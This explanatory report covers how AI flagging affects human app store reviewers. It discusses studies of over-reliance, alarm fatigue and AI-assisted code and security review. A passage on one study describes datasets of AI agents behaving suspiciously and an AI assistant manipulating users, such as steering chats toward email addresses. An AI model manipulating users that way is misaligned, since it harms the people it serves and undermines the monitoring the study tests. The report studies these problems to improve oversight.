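Google's software selects the submissions that people see, while Apple says that people take part in every review. Apple's new safeguards against repeated submissions might create an exception, if they let software return an unchanged app to its developer before anyone has looked at it. But the safeguards might equally be a warning to the developer or a note to the reviewer, and Apple hasn't said which.

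Even if a person still reviews every app, the software changes what the reviewer can expect to find. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 submissions, 1,000 break the rules. The software flags 900 of those and, by mistake, 600 legitimate apps, so 60% of the 1,500 flagged apps break the rules. The other 100 violations are among the 8,500 unflagged apps. A reviewer working through the unflagged apps would find a violation in about one of every 85, compared with one in ten without the software.

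People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in a simulated baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and gave up searching sooner, although the tools were no harder to see.

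This gives a reason to expect a low value for *u*, the share of unflagged rule-breaking apps that a reviewer refuses. It also means better software can make reviewers worse at catching the bad apps it misses. If the software in the example flagged 980 of the 1,000 bad apps, the remaining 20 would be mixed in with more than 8,400 others. The store would be safer overall because the software caught 80 more bad apps, but the human check on unflagged apps would be worth less.

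The size of the effect in app review is uncertain, because trying out an app for several minutes is a different task from looking at an image for a few seconds. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that volunteers who could correct a hasty answer largely avoided the problem. But Wolfe and colleagues later found the prevalence effect in newly trained airport screeners too, so training doesn't seem to remove it. Airports deal with it partly by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. A store could similarly plant known scams among the unflagged apps, which would keep reviewers alert and measure *u*.

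### Where the reviewer looks first

Apple's tools for comparing apps and spotting changes in updates can fill gaps in what a reviewer knows. Epic Games' filing describes a 2017 Apple case study of an app that sold fake virus scanning through a $99.99-a-week subscription. Reviewers rejected the app twice, then approved it because they didn't know about the earlier rejections. A screen that showed the app's history and what had changed since the last rejection might well have prevented the approval.

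Directing reviewers' attention to one problem can also make them miss others. Suppose software flags the budgeting app's access to text messages, and the reviewer spends five of seven minutes working out why the app needs it. That leaves two minutes to check everything else, including whether the app hides the price of a subscription. Radiologists are more likely to overlook a second abnormality in a scan after finding the first, a version of this problem known as "satisfaction of search." Nobody has published a comparable measurement for app reviewers.

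Some developers' complaints fit this pattern. A studio told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple had flagged its games as spam or copies because of generic gameplay or visual style, and that reviewers had overlooked its notes and test accounts. *Apple should improve the App Review process for new app submissions* reports that Apple asked for a screen recording the developer had already uploaded. A reviewer who starts from a similarity match or a checklist and runs out of time before reading the developer's notes would prompt complaints like these, but so would a hurried reviewer working without AI.

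### Finding a problem or confirming one

Apple and Google say that Apple's monitoring of published apps and Google's human review both start from what software has flagged, so the reviewer's task is often to confirm a flag. For Apple's pre-publication review, the change is an inference. A reviewer there can still start with an open question, but a flag on the screen narrows it to whether the software is right.

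Reviewers can only confirm what they are able to check, so whether confirming a model's finding is easier depends on their skills. Epic Games noted in 2021 that Apple's job advertisements for reviewers mostly asked for skills such as teamwork, curiosity and clear communication, and described a thorough knowledge of Apple's operating systems as helpful but not required. Apple may have changed its hiring since then. Someone hired on those criteria may be very good at noticing that an app misleads its users. But if a model highlights the routine that reads text messages, a reviewer who can't read code has to try the app, ask a colleague or trust the model.

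One developer suspects that the reply is partly automatic as well, with reviewers picking from a menu of issues and software drafting the message. In Wiseday's *Apple won't let me show my app*, the maker of a planner that prints a daily page describes a rejection for screenshots that mostly didn't show the app in use. They showed the paper page, which is the point of the product. The developer's guess is based on this one rejection. If it is right, reviewers would find it easier to select a standard violation than to explain why an unusual app doesn't fit any of them.

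Reviewers also get worse at confirming flags if most flags are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submissions are scams, and software flags 90 of them along with 5% of the legitimate apps. Only about 15% of the 585 flags are right, even though the software catches 90% of scams. People who get repeated false alarms learn to respond slowly or not at all, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. In a laboratory study by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, most participants responded to alarms at a rate that roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. A reviewer who treated flags this way would dismiss most of them, including many of the correct ones.

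A store can reduce false alarms by having the software flag only the apps it is more confident about. But this leaves more scams unflagged and gives reviewers less reason to question the remaining flags. Reviewers may stop investigating flags because most are false alarms or because most are correct. No confidence threshold removes both risks, so a store has to check how its reviewers handle both wrong and correct flags.

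### Targets, skills and distressing material

Productivity targets affect which of these habits a reviewer develops. A reviewer who accepts a flag that looks correct can move on in a minute, while one who doubts it must spend time building a case for the app. Under a quota of 50 to 100 apps a day, a reviewer who doubts many flags falls behind.

Besides measuring speed, Apple judged the reviewers CNBC described on whether it later overturned their decisions, according to 9to5Mac. This should discourage careless rejections, but only weakly, since Kosmynka testified that fewer than 1% of rejected developers appeal. It does even less to discourage careless approvals, because developers don't appeal those. It is unknown whether Apple still uses these targets.

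Reviewers may also lose skills that they no longer practise. The best recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than the AI may explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the change happened within months. If app reviewers lose skill in the same way, the loss would affect their review of unflagged apps, where they have no help from the AI.

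Distressing material is a smaller part of app review than of social media moderation, but it does occur. In the second half of 2024, people in the EU sent Apple 44 notices alleging child sexual abuse material in the App Store and 39 alleging incitement to terrorism or violence, out of 2,140. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence et al., 2024) surveyed working moderators and found that those who saw distressing content more often also reported more psychological distress.

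AI could reduce that exposure by removing obviously disturbing apps before anyone sees them, or by blurring images until a reviewer chooses to look. But software that removes harmless apps increases exposure, because the apps left in the queue are more likely to be disturbing. A reviewer might then see far more of the worst material without handling more apps per day, and a manager who only counted completed reviews wouldn't notice.

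## Whether people reviewing content follow wrong suggestions

No public study appears to have measured over-reliance among app reviewers. The evidence comes from experiments in which people did comparable work, such as checking facts, moderating posts, reporting illegal content and reviewing court files. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, so they could see what people did when the model was wrong.

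### Measuring over-reliance

Researchers measure over-reliance by comparing people's accuracy with and without a model's help, separately for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong. Over-reliance is the accuracy people lose with that help on the items the model gets wrong. A single overall accuracy figure can't show this loss, because gains on the other items may offset it.

Let *p* now stand for the share of items on which the model is right, *g* for the accuracy that assistance adds on those items, and *l* for the accuracy it costs on the others. The net effect is

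*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*.

Assistance therefore helps only if *p* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). Suppose, using invented numbers, that *g* is 0.10 and *l* is 0.20. The model must then be right more than two thirds of the time. If it is right about 900 of 1,000 apps, reviewers gain 90 correct decisions and lose 20. If it is right about only 600, they gain 60 and lose 80, and the store would do better without the suggestions.

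The relevant value of *p* is the one for the apps reviewers see. In the earlier hypothetical batch of 10,000 submissions, the software judged 93% correctly, but only 60% of the apps it flagged broke the rules. If a store sent only flagged apps to reviewers, *p* would be 0.6, and with the same *g* and *l*, the software's suggestions would do more harm than good.

Reviewers can't lose more accuracy than they had without the model, so *l* also has an upper limit. If unassisted reviewers judge only 20% of the model's mistakes correctly, *l* can't exceed 0.20, however readily they follow the model. The limit is higher for more skilled reviewers.

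Like any measure of total accuracy, the formula counts a wrongful refusal and a published scam as one error each.

### What earlier experiments found

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had none. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students without it. Some also followed wrong instructions from the aid even though other instruments, which were fully reliable, contradicted it.

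Researchers still compare people with and without an aid in this way. But the 1999 aid gave only prompts and instructions. A language model can add reasons, quotations and a confidence score, any of which might expose a mistake or make it more convincing. Later experiments therefore vary what people see as well as whether they get help.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people had outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI had outperformed people. People may still have done better with AI than without it, so the finding is a warning for app stores mainly where the software is already more accurate than the reviewer.

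But that average covers whole tasks. More recent studies try to find the items that people still judge better than the model does, and to work out what to show people when they judge them.

### Which parts of the advice mislead people

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. One group did their own research online, and nine other groups could also use different versions of an AI assistant. The groups averaged about 72 people, each of whom rated around 36 sentences. The results below cover 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was low and it was right only about 60% of the time.

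| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Higher: 79.3%, against 71.3% unassisted | No clear change: 64.0%, against 61.5% unassisted |
| Verdict only | Higher | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| Verdict and confidence score | Higher | Lower |
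| Verdict, quotations and reasoning | Much higher: 86%, or 84% with a confidence score added | Lower |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

People over-relied on the model when they saw its verdict together with its evidence and reasoning, even though the interface warned them in several places that the information could mislead them. They did not over-rely on it when they saw only the evidence, and this was the only version that raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The size of that gain is approximate, because the figures in the table imply a gain closer to six points than four.

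The formula gives a rough estimate of the harm. The full output, with verdict and reasoning, added about 15 points where the model was right but produced no clear gain overall. If the true overall gain was zero, people lost about 22 points where the model was wrong. With the same *g* and *l*, a set where the model was right 88% of the time, the rate across all the sentences in the study, would show a gain of about ten points. A store could therefore test a screen like this on ordinary submissions, correctly conclude that it works, and then give it to the reviewers of difficult cases, where it produces no overall gain.

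Evidence may be safer because it can remain useful when the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. The quotations came word for word from web pages, and a person could read them and disagree with the model's conclusion. This also complicates the measurement, because Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the model's final verdict was right, and some of the evidence behind its "wrong" items may have been sound.

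For the budgeting app, an evidence-only screen might show the routine that reads text messages, the servers the app contacts and the studio's explanation, without the words "probable spyware". But choosing which evidence to show is also a kind of suggestion. If the model highlights the routine and leaves out the code that keeps the messages on the phone, the reviewer is still likely to conclude, wrongly, that the app is spyware.

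### Arguments for and against

A model can also present arguments for several sides. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this on a task from the DSA, which requires online platforms to let users report illegal content. They showed 450 Prolific participants in Germany a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. Participants had to report the illegal posts and pick the provision of German law each one broke.

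A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. For everyone with AI help, the model was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, 46% of those who saw a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments for and against several.

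The 28-point difference compares two kinds of assistance, so it is not a value for *l*. It does show how much presentation matters when the underlying mistake is the same. In the two-sided version, most people rejected the wrong provision even though the researchers had given it the stronger arguments.

When the model was right, accuracy was slightly higher with the single suggestion, at 86.7% against 82.0%, though the difference may be chance. The single suggestion was also faster, with a median time of about 3 minutes 24 seconds against 3 minutes 56 seconds. If the accuracy difference is real, a single suggestion would be more accurate overall only where the model is right more than about 86% of the time.

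The most damaging mistakes were near misses, in which the model suggested a closely related but incorrect provision. Two-sided arguments also helped most against these mistakes. In app review, a model might flag the budgeting studio for secretly sharing data when the real problem is a vague privacy policy. A reviewer can see that something is wrong but may not notice that the actual problem is different and needs a different remedy.

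Two-sided arguments helped less with the rest of the report and didn't improve the reasons people wrote. When the model proposed an overly broad provision, 92% of people who saw both sides asked for a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference may again be due to chance. The study also provides little evidence about false accusations, because the researchers excluded participants who reported harmless posts.

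Jain and colleagues' test of opposing cases looks less encouraging, since showing people both cases neither helped nor hurt. The results are compatible, because that test compared people who saw two cases with people who had no help. Showing both sides seems to prevent much of the harm from a wrong verdict, but it can also remove the benefit of a correct one.

### Following a wrong suggestion without losing accuracy

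*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that participants adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy didn't fall, so this doesn't necessarily mean that AI misled most of them.

The study used GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and 1,886 questions from nine datasets. The questions ranged from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. About 420 Prolific participants answered questions without assistance. Another 46 participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for a subset of questions on which the model was least confident.

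Assistance raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on the items the model got right. Accuracy also rose on the items it got wrong, from 19.3% to 24.6%, but that difference may be due to chance. In the formula, *g* is 17.4 points, *l* is minus 5.3 points and *p* is 0.38, which gives a net gain of 9.9 points and matches the overall rise from 28.4% to 38.3%. Assistance helped even though the model was usually wrong, because people had little accuracy to lose on the items it got wrong.

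The second suggestion may also have helped. When the model's top answer is wrong, its second can still be right, which presumably explains how people who adopted a suggestion in these cases were correct 22% of the time. Those who rejected the suggestions were correct 29% of the time, but they chose to reject them, so they may have known more to begin with.

Xu and colleagues call the pattern over-reliance because assistance clearly helped only where the model was right. This is a looser use of the term than one that requires accuracy to fall. But the average also hides some losses. On 15 questions, most unassisted people were right, while most assisted people were wrong after seeing two wrong suggestions. Some of these questions involved judging humour or the similarity of films, where people may have an advantage. Others were tedious, and people apparently used the suggestions as a shortcut.

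A store can easily record how often its reviewers accept flags that later prove wrong, but to measure the harm those flags cause, it also needs to know how often reviewers would make the same mistakes without them. If 61% of reviewers reject the budgeting app after a wrong flag and 60% would have rejected it with no flag, the flag hardly matters, and the store's problem is that its reviewers don't understand text-message permissions.

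### Checking fixed requirements

People resisted wrong suggestions better in a study of court files. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles handle as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. A default judgment is a ruling for the side that sued when the other side doesn't respond. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen requirements. The work resembles guideline review in an app store, which also involves written rules, a long queue and a few minutes per case.

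Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not satisfied and links its explanation to highlighted passages in the file. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 26% less time than students without it. Assisted students followed some wrong recommendations that unassisted students would have avoided, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

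These students saw a verdict, an explanation and evidence together, the same combination that misled the fact-checkers. They did better partly because their assistant was right more often, on 87% to 98% of cases depending on the requirement. At its average of about 93%, the assistant raises overall accuracy unless *l* is at least about 13 times as large as *g*. Accuracy could therefore have risen even if students over-relied on the assistant a good deal, so the gain isn't evidence that they kept thinking for themselves.

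Students using the assistant were usually more accurate than either unassisted students or the assistant alone, which is better evidence that they used their own judgement. When checking the debtor's address, for example, unassisted students were right 85% of the time, the assistant 89% and assisted students 92%. Students who merely copied the assistant would have been right 89% of the time. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't show that the assisted students' advantage over the assistant was statistically significant.

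The other likely reason is that students could check most recommendations quickly. If the assistant gives the date of a last payment, the student can click on the highlighted line and read it. Assistance helped most with requirements that otherwise meant searching through many pages, such as the outstanding balance, where errors fell by 62%.

Reviewers can check compliance with some app store rules from a quotation. For example, if the model highlights the relevant sentence in a privacy policy, a reviewer can check in seconds whether the policy mentions text messages. It is harder to confirm from a quotation whether an app's design tricks people into a subscription. Reviewers may also lack the evidence they need, because a malicious app can keep its harmful behaviour on a server until after approval, whereas a court file contains the documents that a claim must rest on.

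The study provides weaker evidence on missed defects because there were few to find. Only six of the 204 paired evaluations involved a defect in the record of who had owned the debt, and students found half of these whether or not they had the assistant. The website also marked unfinished requirements as satisfied when time ran out, which may have favoured the assisted students, who worked faster.

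### Hiding the verdict or judging first

Hiding the model's verdict has the clearest support of the remedies, provided people still get something useful. Fact-checkers who saw only search results avoided over-reliance but were no more accurate. Those who also saw selected quotations were more accurate, and hiding the verdict kept that gain from being lost when the model was wrong.

However, a store that sends only flagged apps to people can't fully hide the software's verdict from them. A reviewer at Google would know an app had arrived because software suspected a violation, even if the screen displayed no score. To hide that, a store would have to mix in apps the software had cleared, which would take more reviewing time but also reveal how many violations the software misses.

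People can instead decide before they see the model's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this along with other designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. As a group, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation alone, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Jain and colleagues note in their review of such work that over-reliance is often a reasonable way to save effort, which would explain the low ratings. A reviewer with a quota has even more reason to save effort and might enter a careless first answer just to see the model's.

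Committing early can also make people stubborn. On some of Xu and colleagues' long reading questions, people seemed to have formed a firm opinion before considering the suggestions, and they rejected correct ones. So judging first may lower both *l* and *g*. It is most attractive where the model is often wrong, or where a mistake is serious enough to justify a second look.

Asking reviewers for an answer before showing them the suggestion also helps with measurement, because that first answer is an unassisted judgement by the same person on the same app. If a store recorded both that answer and the final one, it could count how often reviewers abandoned a correct decision for a wrong suggestion.

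### Routing by confidence

Routing changes which items people judge. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested an early version of routing in content moderation. People wrote rules describing where they trusted a model, and the model acted by itself only on comments that fitted those rules. This performed better than the model alone. Later work has largely replaced the written rules with the model's confidence in each item, which takes less human effort but is harder for a person to inspect.

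In Jain and colleagues' study, people judged a sentence when 62% or fewer of the model's 50 attempts at it agreed. They judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences and got 71% of them right, compared with 60% for the model. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the evidence.

Those gains relied on majority votes among several people. Individuals who saw the evidence correctly judged about 75% of the sentences routed to them, while their majority vote was correct on about 85%. With one such person per sentence, overall accuracy would have been just under 90%. A store that assigns each difficult app to a single reviewer can expect the smaller gain.

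Xu and colleagues found almost no gain from routing. Accuracy was 69.3% with routing and 68.9% for the model alone, and the study was too small to tell whether the difference was real. Most people in the sample knew less than the model about most of the subjects, and only 8.9% of the questions were ones that people got right and the model got wrong. The model's confidence was a poor indicator of which questions those were.

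On the three datasets about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In one of them, people and the model read records of AI agents at work and judged whether the agent had behaved suspiciously. The model was confident and wrong about 40% of the time. Fraudulent apps, though different from these records, are also designed to look legitimate. If a store's model has the same weakness, routing apps by confidence would let the most convincing scams through and send mostly clumsy ones to human reviewers.

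The same datasets suggest another way to divide the work. In conversations where an AI assistant was trying to manipulate a user, people caught social tricks that the model missed, such as steering a chat towards someone's email address, but missed technical threats that it caught, such as suspicious links. A store could therefore have people review apps that might mislead users and leave known malware to software. Xu and colleagues propose assigning reviews based on this kind of difference but haven't tested it, and the pattern comes from a small number of conversations.

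Stores may choose apps for human review based more on risk than on uncertainty, since Google sends people the apps that look like violations. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined a similar arrangement for tweets, in which moderators start with the highest-scoring posts. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so a small team could find many of them quickly, but the rest were scattered among the other 96.8%. Letting software remove everything it flagged would have either removed a lot of harmless content or left much of the hate speech up.

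### What carries over to trained reviewers

The participants in most of these experiments were new to the task, worked for a few hours at most and lost little by being wrong. App reviewers know their rules, work under targets and may see thousands of suggestions a year, so their values of *g* and *l* are probably different.

Only one of these experiments used professional content reviewers, and its results are reassuring. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators had no help with a third of the posts, saw the rule that the post supposedly broke for another third, and saw the offending words highlighted and labelled for the rest. The researchers planted errors in every set. One post in ten broke no rule, and another one in ten broke a rule but, in the sets with explanations, came with a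 wrong one.

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the planted errors. The highlighted words saved them 1.3 seconds per post, about 7% of their time. The bare rule saved no time, and in a survey afterwards most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt or not at all. The accuracy figures are somewhat noisy because the "right" answers came from crowdworkers, who may know less about hate speech policy than the moderators. Still, there is no sign that the moderators simply followed the labels.

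Practice didn't protect the fact-checkers in the same way. Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of people again after they had gained experience, and found that their accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations that had helped them before no longer made a clear difference, and the full output, with verdict, reasoning and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than no help. As people improve, they have fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, and its wrong suggestions can overturn more judgments they would have got right. A screen that helps new reviewers in training could therefore make them less accurate a year later.

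The difference between the two groups may come from their tasks as much as their experience. A moderator can read a whole post in a few seconds and see whether the label fits, but a fact-checker has to search for the answer, so accepting the model's verdict saves much more work. App review includes both kinds of task. Checking a screenshot for offensive words is like the Snapchat task, while finding out where the budgeting app's text messages go is more like fact-checking, especially for a reviewer who can't read code.

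How often the model is wrong also matters, and errors were common in the experiments. The model was wrong about one of the two illegal posts in the DSA study and about 40% of the sentences in the fact-checking comparison. A store's model may be wrong much less often on the suggestions it shows, so reviewers could go for days without seeing a mistake. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show how that affects their vigilance. The law students also had an advantage over working reviewers because they could spend up to ten minutes on cases that court staff handle in about four.

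Appeals and quotas push working reviewers in opposite directions, and a store can't tell which pressure is stronger from a study of paid volunteers.

The experiments also didn't include people trying to fool the model. The researchers planted the mistakes, or the model made them on its own. But a fraudster who adapts an app to get past the software can choose a disguise that will also fool a hurried reviewer.

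## Whether security reviewers catch what the model misses

A security reviewer has to work out whether an app does something harmful that its developer hasn't disclosed. As with content review, the available experiments come from comparable work rather than app stores. They cover code review, in which developers check a program for faults; reverse engineering, in which analysts work out what a finished program does without its original source code; and alert triage, in which security staff separate real attacks from false alarms.

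### Checking a suspicious app

Suppose software has flagged the budgeting app's access to text messages, and a security reviewer receives the app. The reviewer can start by checking whether each permission on the app's list fits its purpose. Reading bank messages fits a budgeting app, but recording sound would not and would be a reason to investigate further.

Permissions only show what an app can do. To see what it does with the messages, the reviewer can read its code. Developers usually submit compiled apps, which phones can run but people can barely read, so the reviewer first uses a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs something close to source code. The reconstruction often lacks the original names and comments, so the routine that reads bank messages may be unlabeled. Malware is even harder to read because its writers commonly scramble the code on purpose, as Jelodar, Bai and colleagues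 (2026) point out in *LLM4CodeRE*.

The reviewer can also run the app on a test phone, send the phone a fake bank message, and watch the network traffic. If the text of the message goes to an unknown server, the studio needs to explain why. If nothing leaves the phone during the test, the app could still send messages at another time. For an update, the reviewer can compare the code with the last approved version, but a fault that the previous reviewer missed will look like approved code.

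### Where a model helps

Language models can help most obviously with reading code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) surveyed 153 people who had used such models for reverse engineering. About 64% had used one to summarise functions (blocks of code that each do one job), but only 17% to look for vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit).

That preference fits how the models performed in an experiment by the same researchers. The models accurately named 85% of the functions that carried out a standard, publicly documented algorithm, while people accurately named 66%. On all other functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that may be due to chance. A model would therefore probably recognise the routine that encrypts the budgeting app's data, but it would have no such advantage over people with the studio's own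 code, which decides where the bank messages go.

A model can also describe an app's likely behaviour, which helps the reviewer choose what to inspect first. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) compared several models' reports on malware with outside threat intelligence. The capabilities matched in 75% to 96% of cases, but the malware family name matched in only 1% to 6%. The reports understated what the malware did in about half of cases and overstated it less often. A reviewer who reads that an app has two harmful capabilities may not look for a third. These figures are approximate because another AI model graded the reports.

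### Where a model misleads

In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, three participants reported a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it, because a model had suggested one. The program had no such flaw. All three spent more than twice the average time on the functions the model had flagged. But misunderstandings were equally common with and without AI, appearing in ten write-ups in each condition. The models may have changed the type of mistake people made more than the number.

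A wrong "benign" verdict can do more damage, especially if it prevents human review. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model read alerts from simulated computer systems and could close those it considered harmless. It closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 33 a day to about three. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had seen evidence of a real attack. The share of attacks that reached an analyst fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

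The analysts, however skilled, could not catch attacks that had already left the queue. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a product that handles suspicious emails in a similar way, resolving those it judges harmless so that analysts don't spend time on them. A store would take the same risk if it let a model clear flagged apps before a person saw them.

A model can also fail to flag a fault. The reviewer can then find it only by looking beyond what the model flagged.

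### Reviewers keep to the places the model points out

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether people do search further. They inserted 48 faults into small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers did a third of the reviews without help and started another third from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). For the rest, they started from a list of every inserted fault, which the researchers falsely presented as AI-generated.

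Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 for those without help, but the additional issues were mostly minor. In one case, ChatGPT recommended adding comments to code that was already easy to understand. The typical developer found half of the inserted faults with or without ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT missed an error in a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16.

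ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the inserted faults, and developers using them reached only about 50%. If the developers kept all the faults ChatGPT had identified, they caught roughly one in seven of those it had missed. Catching half of the missed faults would have brought their total to 71%. This would be the code-review equivalent of a low *u*, the share of unflagged rule-breaking apps that a reviewer refuses.

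The calculation assumes that the faults ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find than the ones it caught. If ChatGPT and unassisted developers mostly find the same easy faults, assistance may not have made the developers miss any more faults. There is some evidence that the overlap is small. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments on 240 proposed code changes with those of human reviewers, and found that ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues people had raised.

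Developers' comments also suggest that the AI narrowed their search. Their reviews covered 484 different lines of code in total without help and 371 with ChatGPT's review, although each individual review covered about as much code in both conditions. Developers with AI help therefore looked at the same places more often. A store that sends a doubtful app to a second reviewer would gain less from the second opinion if both reviewers started from the same AI suggestions.

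The developers seem to have checked the suggestions before accepting them. Those given the complete list of faults kept nearly everything on it, but they took at least as long as developers without help. The study included no planted false faults, so their high acceptance rate isn't evidence of over-reliance.

With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment was also too small to rule out a large effect. Within its margin of error, ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled a developer's odds of finding a given fault. The faults were ordinary programming errors that nobody had tried to hide.

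### Novices gain more than experts

Basque and colleagues asked 24 novices and 24 experts to analyse two small programs each, one with AI help and one without. The participants could read the code but not run it, so the results cover only part of a security reviewer's job. The researchers scored each person's written explanation and divided the score by the time taken.

AI nearly doubled the rate at which novices came to understand a program, from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute. Experts averaged 0.08 without AI and about the same with it. Novices with AI showed no statistically detectable difference from experts, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest one.

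With AI, the experts got through four functions with standard algorithms more than twice as fast, but they took at least three times as long on two functions with custom code. These gains and losses may have offset each other in the experts' average. If app reviewers show the same pattern, a model would save them time on the parts of an app that resemble other software and could slow them down on the parts that don't.

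How people used the models mattered more than how often they used them. Participants who named and annotated more of the code themselves understood it better, but labels the models added had no such relationship with understanding. The ten best performers asked about half as many questions per function as the ten worst, and people who used the vulnerability finder more tended to score lower. Neither result shows that using the models less helps, since people who are stuck have more reason to keep using them.

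A smaller study of actual malware analysis had less clear results. *REx86* (2025) gave cybersecurity students three hours to work out the purpose of a harmless piece of malware, written for the study, that planted evidence against its victim. The reported percentages imply that 8 of 15 students succeeded with a model trained for this kind of code, 5 of 16 with the same model before that training, and 3 of 9 without AI. The differences may be due to chance, but if they are real, the model helped only after the specialized training.

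### Results from alert triage and repair

The evidence that people can catch what a model misses is better in alert triage. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, asked 24 people with computer science backgrounds, none of them professional analysts, to spot intrusions in records of network traffic. They caught 59% of the intrusions alone and 75% with GPT-4, which caught 50% by itself. A slightly larger share of their alarms were also correct when they used GPT-4. But everyone did the unassisted part first and judged only two samples in each part, so practice or luck may explain some of the gain.

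Another 34 people judged whether emails were phishing, and improved slightly with help from an older, smaller model. Across both tasks, people corrected 28 wrong answers after good advice, abandoned eight right answers after bad advice, and ignored correct advice 14 times. In the phishing task, the odds that someone followed the model were nearly five times as high when it worded its answer definitively. A store could therefore reduce the harm from a wrong "benign" verdict by removing confident wording that the model's track record doesn't justify.

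Microsoft reported larger time savings from a trial of its Security Copilot with 149 novice analysts, who worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cautions that Microsoft, which sells the product, ran the evaluation unblinded. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) reports a pilot study of vulnerability repair, a related task, with the main experiment still to come.

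| Study and task | Time | Overall result | Serious faults or attacks | False leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues: code review | No saving: 56 minutes assisted, 42 unassisted | More issues reported | About half of the inserted faults found either way | No planted errors |
| Basque and colleagues: reverse engineering | Experts faster on standard code, slower on custom code | Novices improved, experts did not | More use of the vulnerability finder went with lower scores | Three people reported an invented flaw |
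| Tariq and colleagues: intrusion detection | Not compared | 78% of alarms correct assisted, 73% unassisted | 75% of intrusions caught assisted, 59% unassisted | Five right answers abandoned |
| *Helpful or Harmful?*: repair pilot | 13.8 minutes assisted, 15.6 unassisted | 50% of functional tests passed assisted, 56% unassisted | 50% of security tests passed assisted, 44% unassisted | No fake repairs assisted, two unassisted |

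Assistance helped most where people performed poorly without it. None of these results shows that experienced reviewers find more of the serious faults when they use a model.

### High accuracy on a dataset

Models alone can score far higher than the people in these experiments. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 98 of 100 alerts in one dataset and 34 of 35 in another. The second result is less impressive than it looks because only five of the 35 alerts were real attacks, so a program that dismissed every alert would have been right 86% of the time. GPT-5 missed one of the five attacks.

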